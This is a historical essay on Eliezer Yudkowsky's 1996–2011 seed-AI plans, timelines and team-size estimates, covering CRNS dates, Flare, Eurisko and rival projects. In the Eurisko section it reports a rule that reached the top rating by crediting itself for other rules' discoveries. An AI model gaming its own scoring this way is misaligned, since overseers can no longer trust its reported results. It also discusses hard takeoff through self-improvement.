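Judging by the few hints he gave elsewhere about the later stages, six years looks tight. He expected the compiler after Flare and Aicore had "been around for a few years". If that means three years after the business version of Aicore One, the compiler arrives in about 2007, leaving three years for Aicore Three and a successful Elisson. He intended the stages to overlap, so the schedule isn't contradictory, but it requires the later stages, which involve much deeper research, to go about as fast as the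 ordinary programming before them.

The earlier goal of 2005 fared worse. Under the schedule, there would be no substantial user base before 2004, which left about a year for the rest of the plan. Yudkowsky admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic... but we can always hope."

### CRNS time

The 2010 date comes from an appendix on what he called navigation, the art of choosing between futures. Its main tool is CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work continued at its present pace, nobody intervened, and no other technology on the list arrived first. For instance, the date for uploading assumes researchers have no nanotechnology, and the date for AI assumes they have no computers built by nanotechnology. In practice they might well have both, so a CRNS date measures how far away a technology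 is but may be a poor forecast of when it will arrive.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, later revised to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People with brains modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 |

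He called the figures "best guesses" and said he was skipping over where he got them. Some match what he had told the list in March 1999, when he gave 2020 as the realistic date for seed AI and 2040 as the realistic date for a human to become the first superhuman mind. But the 2040 date in March depended on very advanced nanotechnology, while the Plan's 2040 date for uploading assumes there is none. The two events are not quite identical, but because the date stayed the same when the assumption about nanotechnology was reversed, it was probably only a rough impression of how far off they were.

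The AI date also leaves out "Specialists", his word for people with an extreme and narrow talent, and he counted himself as one. So the CRNS date for AI, like the twenty years he gave Hofstadter and Lenat, seems to be an estimate that excludes his own contribution.

Only the nanotechnology entry has a stated source and a spread of probabilities. In 1995, *Wired* had quoted Eric Drexler as predicting nanotechnology for 2015. Yudkowsky combined this with other experts' guesses, adjusted for progress since 1995, and estimated a 95% chance that it would come between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of technical breakthroughs and large new investments.

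AI was forecast for 2020 and nanotechnology for 2010, but AI had to come first: "Hence the PtS target date of 2005-2010 CRNS." (PtS is Yudkowsky's abbreviation for the Plan.) These figures come from the revised copy, but the reasoning was probably in the original too, because the contents list Yudkowsky posted on 1 January 2000 already has sections called "CRNS Time" and "Deadlines".

He considered how much work a seed AI would take only after deriving the target date, to check whether it was possible at all. He judged that money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily, so closing a gap of ten to fifteen years was plausible, while bringing uploading forward by thirty years was "basically impossible". Because he had not based 2010 on the work required, he called it the probable deadline and wrote that it was "not the most likely date". His own estimate for AI at the current rate of progress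 was ten years later.

### What the target would have bought

His probabilities for when nanotechnology would arrive also show how good a deadline 2010 was. If the chance outside each of his ranges splits evenly between too early and too late, and the probability rises steadily between the years he named, then on the curve with a midpoint of 2012, nanotechnology has about a 12% chance of arriving before 2005, about 37% before 2010, and 97.5% before 2020. Moving the whole curve two years earlier raises the first two figures to about 18% and 50%.

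So a team that hit the 2010 target would still have had about an even chance of being too late, which explains why he preferred 2005. A team that relied on the current rate of AI progress would almost certainly have been too late. In the appendix he advised judging an action by how much it changes the probabilities, regardless of how high or low they are. By that rule he could reasonably aim for a year he thought he would probably miss, as long as trying improved the odds, so the target is a poor guide to when he expected to finish.

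The deadline was also weak, because Yudkowsky was timing his project against nanotechnology, whose development he understood less well than that of seed AI. He expected the invention of nanotechnology to lead rapidly to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. He reasoned that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that helped keep the peace during the Cold War, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and that he could not find an account of what stages nanotechnology would pass through, what each would make possible, or how long the software would take.

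The deadline also kept moving earlier, from Drexler's 2015 to 2012 and then 2010. In a section on what to do if nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky wrote that it was beginning to look "more on the order of 2005". He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, and that finishing by 2005 was possible but "damned tenuous". The date for AI moved closer because the news about nanotechnology had become more alarming, while nothing he reported about AI had changed.

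If nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky's first priority was to keep part of humanity alive in space stations, a position closer to den Otter's than the one he had seemed to take in March. He thought the most effective single measure was to design a cruder seed AI in advance and keep it ready for the computers that nanotechnology would make possible. This AI would be less intelligent but would search through far more possibilities to make up for it, much as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov. If brute force could reach human intelligence at all, the Singularity would then come shortly after those computers were built. Yudkowsky left open whether it could, but thought the evidence from evolution made it worth trying.

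## Mid-2000 to 2002: the new institute shortens the schedule

Yudkowsky's ten-year plan was eight months old when he marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000, according to Timelines Wiki. He and the Atkinses had founded the Singularity Institute five weeks earlier. In a note at the top of the surviving copy, he wrote that the institute might not need to start an AI industry and did not currently plan to develop its software as open source. A private research team would design a seed AI in three stages instead of the Plan's fourteen.

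The Plan had argued the opposite. In its opening chapter he wrote that a mind was too complex for any one project "with a realistic level of funding". A team working alone would use up its money on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools for making better tools.

The note attributes the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which "may make it possible" to build one with fewer resources, and refers readers to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected. The institute had not started writing the AI, so the only evidence for the shorter schedule was a written design.

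### Three stages

Yudkowsky worked on that design for two years. He released the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000 and a fuller edition in September. He called the September edition "the first serious attempt" to design an AI that could become smarter than people, as quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001, and he announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* on SL4 in April 2002.

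On 5 August 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told SL4 in *Milestones for GISAI* how a team would build such a mind. (GISAI is *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.) The programmers would first get the parts working separately, then make them all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, meaning one whose contents they had chosen in advance. He required general machinery with no special-case code, but the programmers could pick a single thought and keep debugging until it worked.

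After that, the work would split into three tracks. The first was symbols, which correspond roughly to concepts. Programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, using a remembered example that the AI could match ball for ball against what it perceived. They would move on to "three sets of four billiard balls", and then to "number". Next they would delete the symbol for "three", put the AI in a simple model world where the idea was obvious and useful, and see whether it formed the symbol again without help.

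The second track was thoughts. The AI would start with fixed templates with a few blanks to fill in, and end up combining symbols as freely as a speaker combines words. The third was deliberation, in which one thought triggers another. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI partway along all three tracks could learn tic-tac-toe. He expected that getting an AI to form the concept of "number" by itself would be extremely difficult.

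All of this belonged to the first of the three stages:

1. The AI reaches general intelligence. In the meantime it modifies itself unintelligently, with rules that improve other rules, as EURISKO did.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design, and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. The AI's skills, especially at design, rise to human levels, or it gets more computing power, or both, until the Singularity.

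By the third stage the programmers' work would look "more like teaching and less like programming".

The note on the Plan doesn't explain where the saving would come from. Judging by the milestones, it would come from the new design, in which a small team would write the machinery for forming concepts once and the AI would use it to learn each field. Under the Plan, companies would have written a separate module for each field, so human labour would have grown with the number of fields. If concept formation failed, the new program would have only a few hand-written ideas about billiard balls. The saving therefore depended on concept formation, which included the step he thought extremely difficult.

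The first new stage covers most of what the Plan had spread over three versions of Aicore, so having fewer stages doesn't mean there is less to do. Yudkowsky gave no duration for any of the three versions, and said only that the third would probably go faster than the others.

He was also unsure at which stage the AI would no longer need people. He defined a "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that needs no significant human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He wrote that a cautious forecaster should assume that even humanlike intelligence would take a great deal of work and come only in the third stage, while someone responsible for safety should assume that a takeoff could begin in the second stage, or even the first. He himself guessed that it would begin after the AI could think in a humanlike way but well before it equalled a human.

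Seven weeks earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had drawn a similar distinction between assumptions that are conservative for a futurist and those that are conservative for a designer of Friendly AI. This distinction affects how to read his dates, since he could take an early year seriously as a precaution without thinking it likely. He told SL4 that he knew how to build many things he believed sufficient for a takeoff, but he didn't know whether all of them were necessary. He therefore couldn't conclude from an unfinished component that there was still plenty of time.

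### Why 2025 became 2008

The years came from a different argument. When Jim Fehlinger noticed in January 2001 that the date had moved to 2008, he asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a software breakthrough or a new kind of hardware. Yudkowsky gave four reasons, and the main one was software. He had once imagined the human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but he said he had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of linked ordinary computers.

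His second reason was a lower estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence. He assumed that the brain's components run at about 200 steps per second, so the brain has to use enormous numbers of them in parallel, even for jobs that a computer would naturally do one step at a time. He pointed out that a spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power if it ran on 200-hertz processors. He concluded that a computer could match human intelligence with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the power he had previously estimated.

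Under his 1996 method, that reduction alone is enough to explain the new date. It removes 10 to 13 doublings, or 15 to 20 years at eighteen months each. Subtracting those years from 2025 gives a date between 2005 and 2010, and 2008 is close to the middle. Yudkowsky didn't say he had calculated it this way. The reduction also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^17 operations per second to 10^13 or 10^14, which is close to Moravec's.

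Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked Yudkowsky where he had written this up and whether anyone had reviewed it. He replied that he wasn't "making a career out of that argument", any more than he had out of the old figures of 10^17 and 2025. He thought his responsibility was to pick the best argument he had and make his best guess from it. This is a reasonable way to guess, but the argument shows only that a fast serial machine can avoid some of the brain's parallel work, not how much. Depending on the amount, the saving could be 15 years, 20 years or almost nothing.

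Third, nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the Singularity had also beaten his expectations, though by less.

His last reason was that he had begun asking a different question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension, which meant estimating a year by which the Singularity would almost certainly have happened. Now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity, which meant estimating the earliest year it might happen. Some of the move from 2025 to 2008 may therefore not reflect any change in his beliefs about AI.

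Samantha Atkins also wanted to see the development plan, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky answered that he had said he *thought* he knew how to build a seed AI, and had not claimed to have written the design down or hired anyone. Before work could begin, he said, the institute needed tax-exempt status, then a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, then money and suitable engineers. It had its tax exemption by April 2001. Two years later he was still telling SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", according to Timelines Wiki.

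### A wish, a target and a guess

Yudkowsky and the institute gave several dates in this period.

| When | Statement | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | He would like AI done by 2005; other researchers would take until 2020 | Wish; projection that leaves him out | Yudkowsky, list message |
| January 2001 | 2008, in a range that goes up to 2020 | Projection | Yudkowsky, list message |
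| Undated, after July 2000 | 2005, with a hundred million dollars a year | Wish with a funding condition | Later quotation |
| Undated, after July 2000 | The institute would like to finish "in 2008 or so" | Target | Later quotation |
| 2001, by a later account | 2005 to 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Projection that depends on funding | *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Projection | Yudkowsky, list message |

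The two undated statements come from one passage, which survives because someone quoted it in a later online discussion. Yudkowsky mentions the institute in it, so he wrote it after July 2000, and presumably well before 2005. He begins by denying that he projects a date for the Singularity and says instead, "I have a 'target date'."

Yudkowsky had hoped for seed AI by 2005 since before the institute existed. In September 1999 he said that AI researchers would take until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. This confirms that his 2020 date for AI at the current rate left out his own work. In the later passage, he thought a hundred million dollars a year would give him "a reasonable chance" of success by 2005. Nobody gave him close to that much. When the investor Peter Thiel offered to match donations to the institute in December 2005, he set a limit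 of $100,000, a thousandth of what Yudkowsky had wanted for each year. Because the forecast depended on that funding, the absence of a seed AI in 2005 doesn't refute it, though it is fair to doubt that the money could have produced a working theory of concept formation in under five years.

He set no such condition on the range he gave in January 2002. Some years later he explained that his "real guess" had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until it "didn't seem very likely" that the Singularity would fall outside them. So he did have a projection, even though he said he had only a target. The institute's target of 2008 was the earliest year of that guess and made no allowance for delay.

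He did not say how unlikely "not very likely" was. If he meant a 5% chance on each side, the public range was a 90% forecast, and if he meant 15%, it was a 70% forecast. He also used no new evidence to set the range, and only stretched the original guess by three years at one end and five at the other. The ends match his two figures from September 1999, the year he hoped for and the year he expected without his involvement. He may have had those in mind when he chose the range.

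*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes the institute's 2001 statement that it expected its "final stage AI" to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020. One of the essay's critics quoted a longer version, in which the institute calls the dates "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". A later catalogue of failed predictions leaves out that warning, describes the predicted event as seed AI "going critical", and gives *Creating Friendly AI* as the original source. An AI goes critical when its self-improvement begins to sustain itself, and it reaches transhumanity when it surpasses people, which could be some time later.

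The essay's wording is safer to use, although the 2001 date comes from the essay and not from a dated copy of the institute's text. The January 2002 message gives the same outer range, which is good evidence that the quotation is genuine.

### Dates from Atkins and the lists

Brian Atkins joined the January 2001 discussion to defend the 2008 date. He wrote that computing power was "not going to be a problem for Singularity in 2008", because chips would be fast enough by then and networks could link them together. He also considered some form of molecular electronics, with enormous quantities of memory at very low prices, "almost for sure by 2008". Atkins was forecasting hardware and left the software to Yudkowsky, who, in contrast, thought he could manage with a cluster of ordinary machines.

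A year later, Rafal Smigrodzki mentioned on the list that the Singularity was predicted for 2006. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of only one person who predicted that, Dan Clemmensen, whose idea for a self-optimizing compiler Yudkowsky had used in the Plan. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) answered that he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's own. He had searched the archives and found that in January 2001 Yudkowsky put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025.

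That was a misreading, because the range had ended at 2020. Yudkowsky didn't remember the prediction and took Smigrodzki's word for it. The 2006 date had some basis, since in March 1999 Yudkowsky had given it as the most optimistic date for his own seed AI. People on the list were getting his dates wrong within a year, and he could not always correct them.

In January 2003, Dani Eder proposed a method on SL4 based on prices. He estimated that a computer doing one design engineer's work around the clock would be worth about $3 million, and he put the brain's computing power at between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations per second. Computers would therefore become cheaper than engineers when the cost of a trillion operations per second fell to between $30,000 and $30. He added seven years for people to put the machines to use.

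Eder's method has an advantage over the 1996 one because it estimates when companies would have a reason to replace engineers and allows time for them to do it. But his two prices differ by a factor of a thousand. If prices halve every eighteen months, that is fifteen years of uncertainty before he adds the seven years. His range for the brain's computing power also runs from the top of Yudkowsky's new estimate to Yudkowsky's old one, so the list was no closer to agreeing on the most important number. Like the earlier hardware forecasts, the method doesn't account for software.

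### What became of Flare

Flare, the programming language that came first in the Plan, became much less important to the institute. In April 2001 Adrian Tymes, a list member, read the Plan and concluded that the seed AI could not get past its early stages without Flare. Atkins told him that the language was now "nice if you got it, but not absolutely necessary". The institute would draft a specification that summer and then look for someone to manage the project full time. It planned to start coding the AI late in 2001, probably in Python, and could "struggle along" in existing languages if nobody built Flare.

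Yudkowsky put it differently in August, when he told SL4 that Flare was "necessary" but added that the milestones for seed AI had nothing to do with it. By then the institute had launched the project under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting it. Flare programs could easily modify the language, so programmers could write more powerful tools, and the AI could examine and change its own source code.

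In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute told programmers that the Flare programming language would solve problems no other language realistically could. The Singularity Institute (2001) was more cautious about timing on the project's overview page, where it hoped to see the first line of code in late August. It expected to start the AI before Flare was ready, and to write "pseudo-Flare programs in Python" in the meantime.

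If the Plan started when Myshkin took over Flare in July 2001, then by Yudkowsky's old estimates the language would have been stable enough for AI work between mid-2002 and mid-2003. The full ten-year schedule would have ended in mid-2011, so the institute would have missed its 2010 deadline even if every step had gone as he estimated. The institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003.

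## 1999 to 2005: how few programmers were thought necessary

Yudkowsky's estimate of how many programmers were needed fell faster than his predicted dates did. Some time after writing the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998, he claimed that he could build a superhuman intelligence for what other people estimated self-replicating machines would cost. Eugene Leitl put the low end of that estimate at about a billion dollars and asked for a schedule that allowed for the "mythical man-month", a reference to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which explains why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Yudkowsky answered that his figure was pure intuition, based on how many programmers and how much time he thought the design would need. He added that it made sense for this to be the largest program humanity ever wrote, since it would be the last one humanity had to write.

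If a programmer cost $100,000 a year, a billion dollars would pay for 10,000 programmer-years. Within a few years, Yudkowsky was planning to build seed AI with a small private team.

### Two developers and an industry

*The Plan to Singularity* includes budgets for the institute he wanted someone to found. They survive only in the revised copy, but they almost certainly date from January 2000, because they cover the launch of an institute that already existed when he revised the plan.

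Yudkowsky thought that three part-time volunteers could begin with no money, though slowly. With around $30,000, the institute could launch the work and hope that a grant arrived before the money ran out. He preferred to start with two full-time developers, himself on Aicore and another on Flare. His best guess was that this would take about $100,000 to start. He wanted $300,000 available so that the project could last at least three years, at $100,000 a year for two salaries, equipment and everything else.

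He described later growth by order of magnitude but gave no dates, because the institute would move up a level whenever the money arrived, which he thought was mostly a matter of chance.

| Funding | Who it would pay for | What he expected from it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Nobody; legal fees only | The right to apply for grants and accept donations |
| $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers | The first few years of work on Flare and Aicore |
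| About $10 million | Development teams, writers, at least one evangelist | Flare and Aicore taken as far as necessary, "given indefinite time", and a minimal start on Elisson |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Research in depth, rapid development, mass publicity | The Singularity, perhaps before a nanotechnological war |

Yudkowsky warned that these figures might not even be the right order of magnitude, and complained that it was amazingly hard to find out what non-profits cost to run. His one comparison was the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999. Foresight was an educational charity, so its accounts could help him estimate the cost of running an office but not of programming an AI.

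Once the institute had a major sponsor or some grants, he expected it to employ "a couple of dozen people", including a few researchers and some public relations staff. He thought they might be too few to finish by 2005 or 2010 but could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time. In the same document, he said a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. So small a staff could be enough only because volunteers and companies would do most of the programming. He rejected venture capital partly because an investor would probably insist on keeping the code private, which would leave him with ten full-time developers instead of "one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers".

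The couple of dozen were therefore only the payroll. His estimate of the work itself was still an industry.

### A small private team

After the institute's founding, Yudkowsky dropped his plan to build an industry but still intended to employ a paid private team. He didn't give the team's size in the note he added to the Plan, and in early 2001 he wrote only that the institute would hire "some number of highly intelligent engineers".

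In July 2001 Yudkowsky explained on the mailing list why the project would not be open source. He said that volunteers gather around code that already does something impressive, and that a general intelligence might need an enormous amount of programming before it could do anything at all. He added that an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", especially at the beginning, rather than the scattered, loosely coordinated group that open source suits.

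A list member who went by the name Reason suggested a compromise. The tightly knit team could design a framework, define how components would connect to it, then publish it and see who turned up to build them. This was close to what Yudkowsky had proposed eighteen months earlier. But in the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that coding AI would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". Under the Plan, he had meant to hand Flare to another competent programmer and let strangers write modules for cash flow or chess. Now he thought he couldn't give any part of the early work to someone who didn't understand the rest.

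That requirement limits the size of a team. If every member has to keep up with every other member's thinking, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. Brooks had used this count to explain why large software projects bog down. Six people make 15 pairs, 24 make 276, and a thousand volunteers would make almost half a million. But Yudkowsky also predicted that the problem would "expand as we try to solve it", and a small team that cannot grow is poorly equipped to handle an expanding problem.

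He addressed would-be recruits in "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", which he later agreed was written in about 2002. Readers who discussed it years afterwards remembered mainly its high standards. By their account, he warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. They also recalled him saying that there would be a limited number of places for programmers who fell short of genius, and that everyone else could donate money.

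He later explained that the professional skills he needed did not exist, so he looked for proof of talent and fast learning, such as success at the International Mathematical Olympiad or in programming contests. He also wanted older people with experience. He aimed to fit as many different kinds of genius as possible into what he called a very small group, without giving a number.

By about 2002 the institute's expected start of programming had slipped by several years, even though Yudkowsky's public range for the Singularity still began in 2005. In April 2001 Brian Atkins had expected coding to begin late that year. In the document, Yudkowsky told recruits that they would probably work in Java. Some readers found it comic that he demanded superhuman programmers and then gave them an ordinary business language. He explained that he had been guessing which language would be the most practical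 "in a few years", when coding began.

The institute later said that the high standard had also kept more than one brilliant and capable person from getting in touch, for fear of not being good enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had set the standard only for the final programming team, but several readers had taken it to apply to everyone who might work at the institute.

Most of the positions the institute did fill were not for programmers. The contents list of the Singularity Institute's May 2004 newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, introduces an executive director, Tyler Emerson, and an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov. It has more than a dozen items, one of which is on the AI project. In 2012, according to *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, the institute was still working towards having a development team but was no longer sure that it should host one.

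### Why a few people might be enough

The argument for a small team starts from the claim that the obstacle to AI is insight. In the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that hard work alone seldom produces a fundamental breakthrough, which takes "either genius or a lucky experiment". He quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who joked that success would need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky thought earlier researchers had already supplied some of this. He hoped that the rest came to 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Eric Drexler, and that he could fill Drexler's role.

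The joke still leaves a lot of work for other people. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, so three tenths of it would be about 39,000. In January 2000 he expected the AI industry to do this work. When he stopped relying on the industry, his new design gave the work to the AI itself.

The size of the team depends on how early the AI can take over the programming. Suppose the whole job is the 10,000 programmer-years that a billion dollars would have bought. Ten people working from 2000 to 2008 would supply 80 programmer-years, or 0.8% of the total, leaving the AI to do the other 99.2%. Yudkowsky believed his design had reduced the total, but even if it cut the work to a tenth, ten people would complete only 8% of it by 2008. They would also have to solve concept formation themselves before the AI could take over.

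The need for insight could equally be a reason to have more people. If each researcher has an independent 1% chance per year of finding the missing idea, ten researchers have just under a 10% chance of finding it within a year, while a thousand are almost certain to. The small team has the advantage only if nearly everyone outside it has no chance at all. Yudkowsky believed something like this. In the Plan he wrote that the ideas he already had were enough and that he wasn't relying on finding another genius. He added that "we'll look back on that in five years and laugh our heads off". If he himself proved insufficient, he advised searching as widely as possible, which is hard to do with a closed team of a few people.

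In September 2005 Justin Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, forwarded to SL4 a discussion from a smaller list for people who hoped to build seed AI. In it, Michael Wilson also doubted "the real value of a large implementation team". But he thought nobody could solve the problem without building on earlier work and studying the failed attempts of "geniuses and fools alike", so a small team would still depend on the work of many other researchers.

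Even if AI needs a few exceptional people, it does not follow that a small organisation will employ them. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong essay, expresses puzzlement that Yudkowsky seemed to expect a small non-profit to beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI, and even to think that their size might be a handicap. It quotes him from a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, saying that when governments try to develop AI, what happens "is nothing", although he allowed that this might change over the next few decades. The failure of government projects up to 2011 is weak evidence for his view, because small projects had not produced human-level AI either.

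Large companies could also recruit from the same pool. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) told the institute that few of the impressive people connected with it explicitly endorsed its ability to carry out its mission. The institute's representative named some supporters and added that Google's team for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had hired "a friend of the community" and might soon hire another.

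### Eurisko

The main precedent for the Plan was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. Lenat stored both concepts and heuristics as records with named slots, so heuristics could operate on other heuristics as well as on concepts. For example, if a rule usually wasted time but had occasionally helped, Eurisko could create a narrower version and try that instead. Each rule also had a worth rating that rose or fell with its results.

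Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. After simulating many battles, it settled on a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, which human players considered absurd. Lenat won the American championship with this fleet in 1981. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, and he won again with a new design. Eurisko also proposed new components for three-dimensional microchips.

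Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He considered a program promising if it did at least one thing that no human had done, and Eurisko's fleets clearly pass that test. He thought an Aicore One that only matched Eurisko would be enough for the early stages. Reading Lenat's papers also convinced him that the main talent a designer of minds needs is the ability "to grit your teeth" and write every feature the program requires, however much work it takes. He guessed that this was a programmer's ability, which was one reason he planned to recruit programmers instead of academic AI researchers.

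Lenat wrote Eurisko more or less alone, so it is fair evidence that one person can write a program that improves some of its own rules. It is much weaker evidence that such a program can keep improving. Lenat checked its work about every twelve hours of running time, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Without supervision, the program could also go wrong in ways that were hard to foresee. One rule reached the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

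Nobody else could test the method's limits, because Lenat had not released the program. Yudkowsky remarked that a thousand programmers would be playing with the source code if they could get it. He had only Lenat's own account, which described a handful of successes in fields Lenat had chosen and prepared.

Yudkowsky also used Eurisko to set aside the rest of AI's history. He thought every other AI program had captured at most one facet of thought, so Eurisko was the only real attempt at a mind, and "it did pretty well". He found it "oddly comforting" that there was "no long history of failure to contend with". But researchers had been promising human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of them had thought they were attempting it. Counting only Eurisko leaves a sample of one, which he had chosen partly because it had worked.

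Lenat himself concluded from Eurisko that a program needs a great deal of common-sense knowledge before it can learn much on its own. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand, and in 1986 he estimated that it would take about 350 person-years. Yudkowsky rejected this approach, and in the Plan he listed "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge" among the mistakes of earlier AI. Still, Lenat knew Eurisko best, and he thought the next step would take hundreds of person-years of work, which he did not expect Eurisko to do.

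### Goertzel and Voss

Ben Goertzel, another member of the lists, was also building a general AI at the time and already had a large program, the Webmind AI Engine. On 30 April 2001 he estimated that turning it into "a real AI" would take 15 to 30 people one to three years, which meant finishing between the spring of 2002 and the spring of 2004. The work would total 15 to 90 person-years, or 30 to 45 if the larger staff took the shorter time and the smaller staff took the longer.

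Goertzel was responding to a suggestion that an AI was too complicated for a small team to build in a year or two, and that it would be better to provide a framework that many people could contribute to. He partly agreed, and hoped to release a more solid version of his engine in late 2001 that others could add to. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, was moving away from outside contributors.

Ten months later, Goertzel (2002) was looking for staff. In *New Novamente team members sought*, he told SL4 that his new project, Novamente, was the successor to Webmind. He and his colleagues believed that when complete it would be a seed AI "capable of initiating a hard takeoff". They had a fairly complete mathematical design in an unpublished 300-page manuscript, which was more than the institute had, but he was "not terribly optimistic" about finding anyone to join. His forecast of one to three years had depended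 on having 15 to 30 people, so it can't be scored if he never had them, and it was of little use for predicting the date.

Peter Voss ran a company called Adaptive AI in Los Angeles. His December 2002 advertisement, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss 2002), was for "one or two" full-time people to help design and run tasks for training and testing the company's system, which apparently already existed. He offered them mainly shares and satisfaction, with a little cash. The advertisement doesn't say how many people he already had or when he expected to finish, so it can't be compared with Goertzel's estimate as a forecast.

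Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Voss had different designs, but each was trying to build a general intelligence with a staff small enough to fit in one room. None of them had the money to hire a thousand programmers in 2002, and a founder who believed the job required that many would have had little reason to start. The people who did start were likely to be those who thought a few programmers would be enough, so their agreement on this point is weaker evidence than it looks.

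## 2002 to 2011: how the forecasts were withdrawn

The institute appears to have last published an expected year in 2001, and Yudkowsky last gave a firmly dated forecast in a list message of January 2002. Both forecasts gave the range 2005 to 2020.

Neither seems to have publicly withdrawn the range. The nearest thing to a retraction in Yudkowsky's own words is an undated remark that a LessWrong reader later found through Google. It begins, "A few years back I would have said 2005 to 2020." He then explained how he had widened a narrower guess, but the lines the reader copied include no new range. Another reader wrote that Yudkowsky had disavowed the old range in favour of a broader probability distribution. In the notice on his website disowning his early work, he passes no judgement on particular dates.

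People on the lists gradually stopped associating Yudkowsky with dates. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger had teased him about a Singularity that kept getting closer. In May 2006 another list member, Bob Seidensticker, began a question to him with "You're very skeptical of future predictions". Some time after LessWrong opened in 2009, the institute appealed for help in *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*. One reader, who had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky, asked what the hurry was. The reader knew of nothing at the institute "with any kind of schedule" apart from a change of leadership, some summer programming projects and LessWrong.

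By 2011 people on LessWrong were making much looser claims than Yudkowsky had ten years earlier, when he told Fehlinger that he could rely on a Singularity by 2025. *intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1*, part of a draft book chapter, argues only that humans may create human-level AI in this century. It doubts that intuition or expert opinion can supply a date, though it notes that people still have to decide how much to save for retirement.

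Other forecasters dealt with their old dates more openly. Vinge repeated his 1993 range in 2010. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1997 that it was plausible to expect superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he added in 2008 that he didn't think the probability was more than half, so readers could see both his original claim and how far he still believed it.

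### The realisation of late 2002

On 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he had changed course in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of autobiographical posts. He wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI proposals of "Eliezer1997", his name for himself in 1997, and realised that carrying them out would have been a catastrophe.

He traced the mistake to a belief that the Singularity could not go wrong. He had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he assumed that if people survived, a Singularity would follow and produce minds too intelligent to turn out badly. By 2001 he had recognised Friendly AI as a problem, but he did not stop, because he did not feel that failure was a real possibility. He had also built careful arguments for continuing at full speed, including reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake.

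In late 2002 he decided that those arguments were worthless, since a good argument for taking a risk doesn't make the risk smaller. He wrote that he "hadn't been updating" for six years, which dates the error to late 1996, when he announced his first essay on the Singularity. He now thought he should have waited until he knew positively that it was safe to go on.

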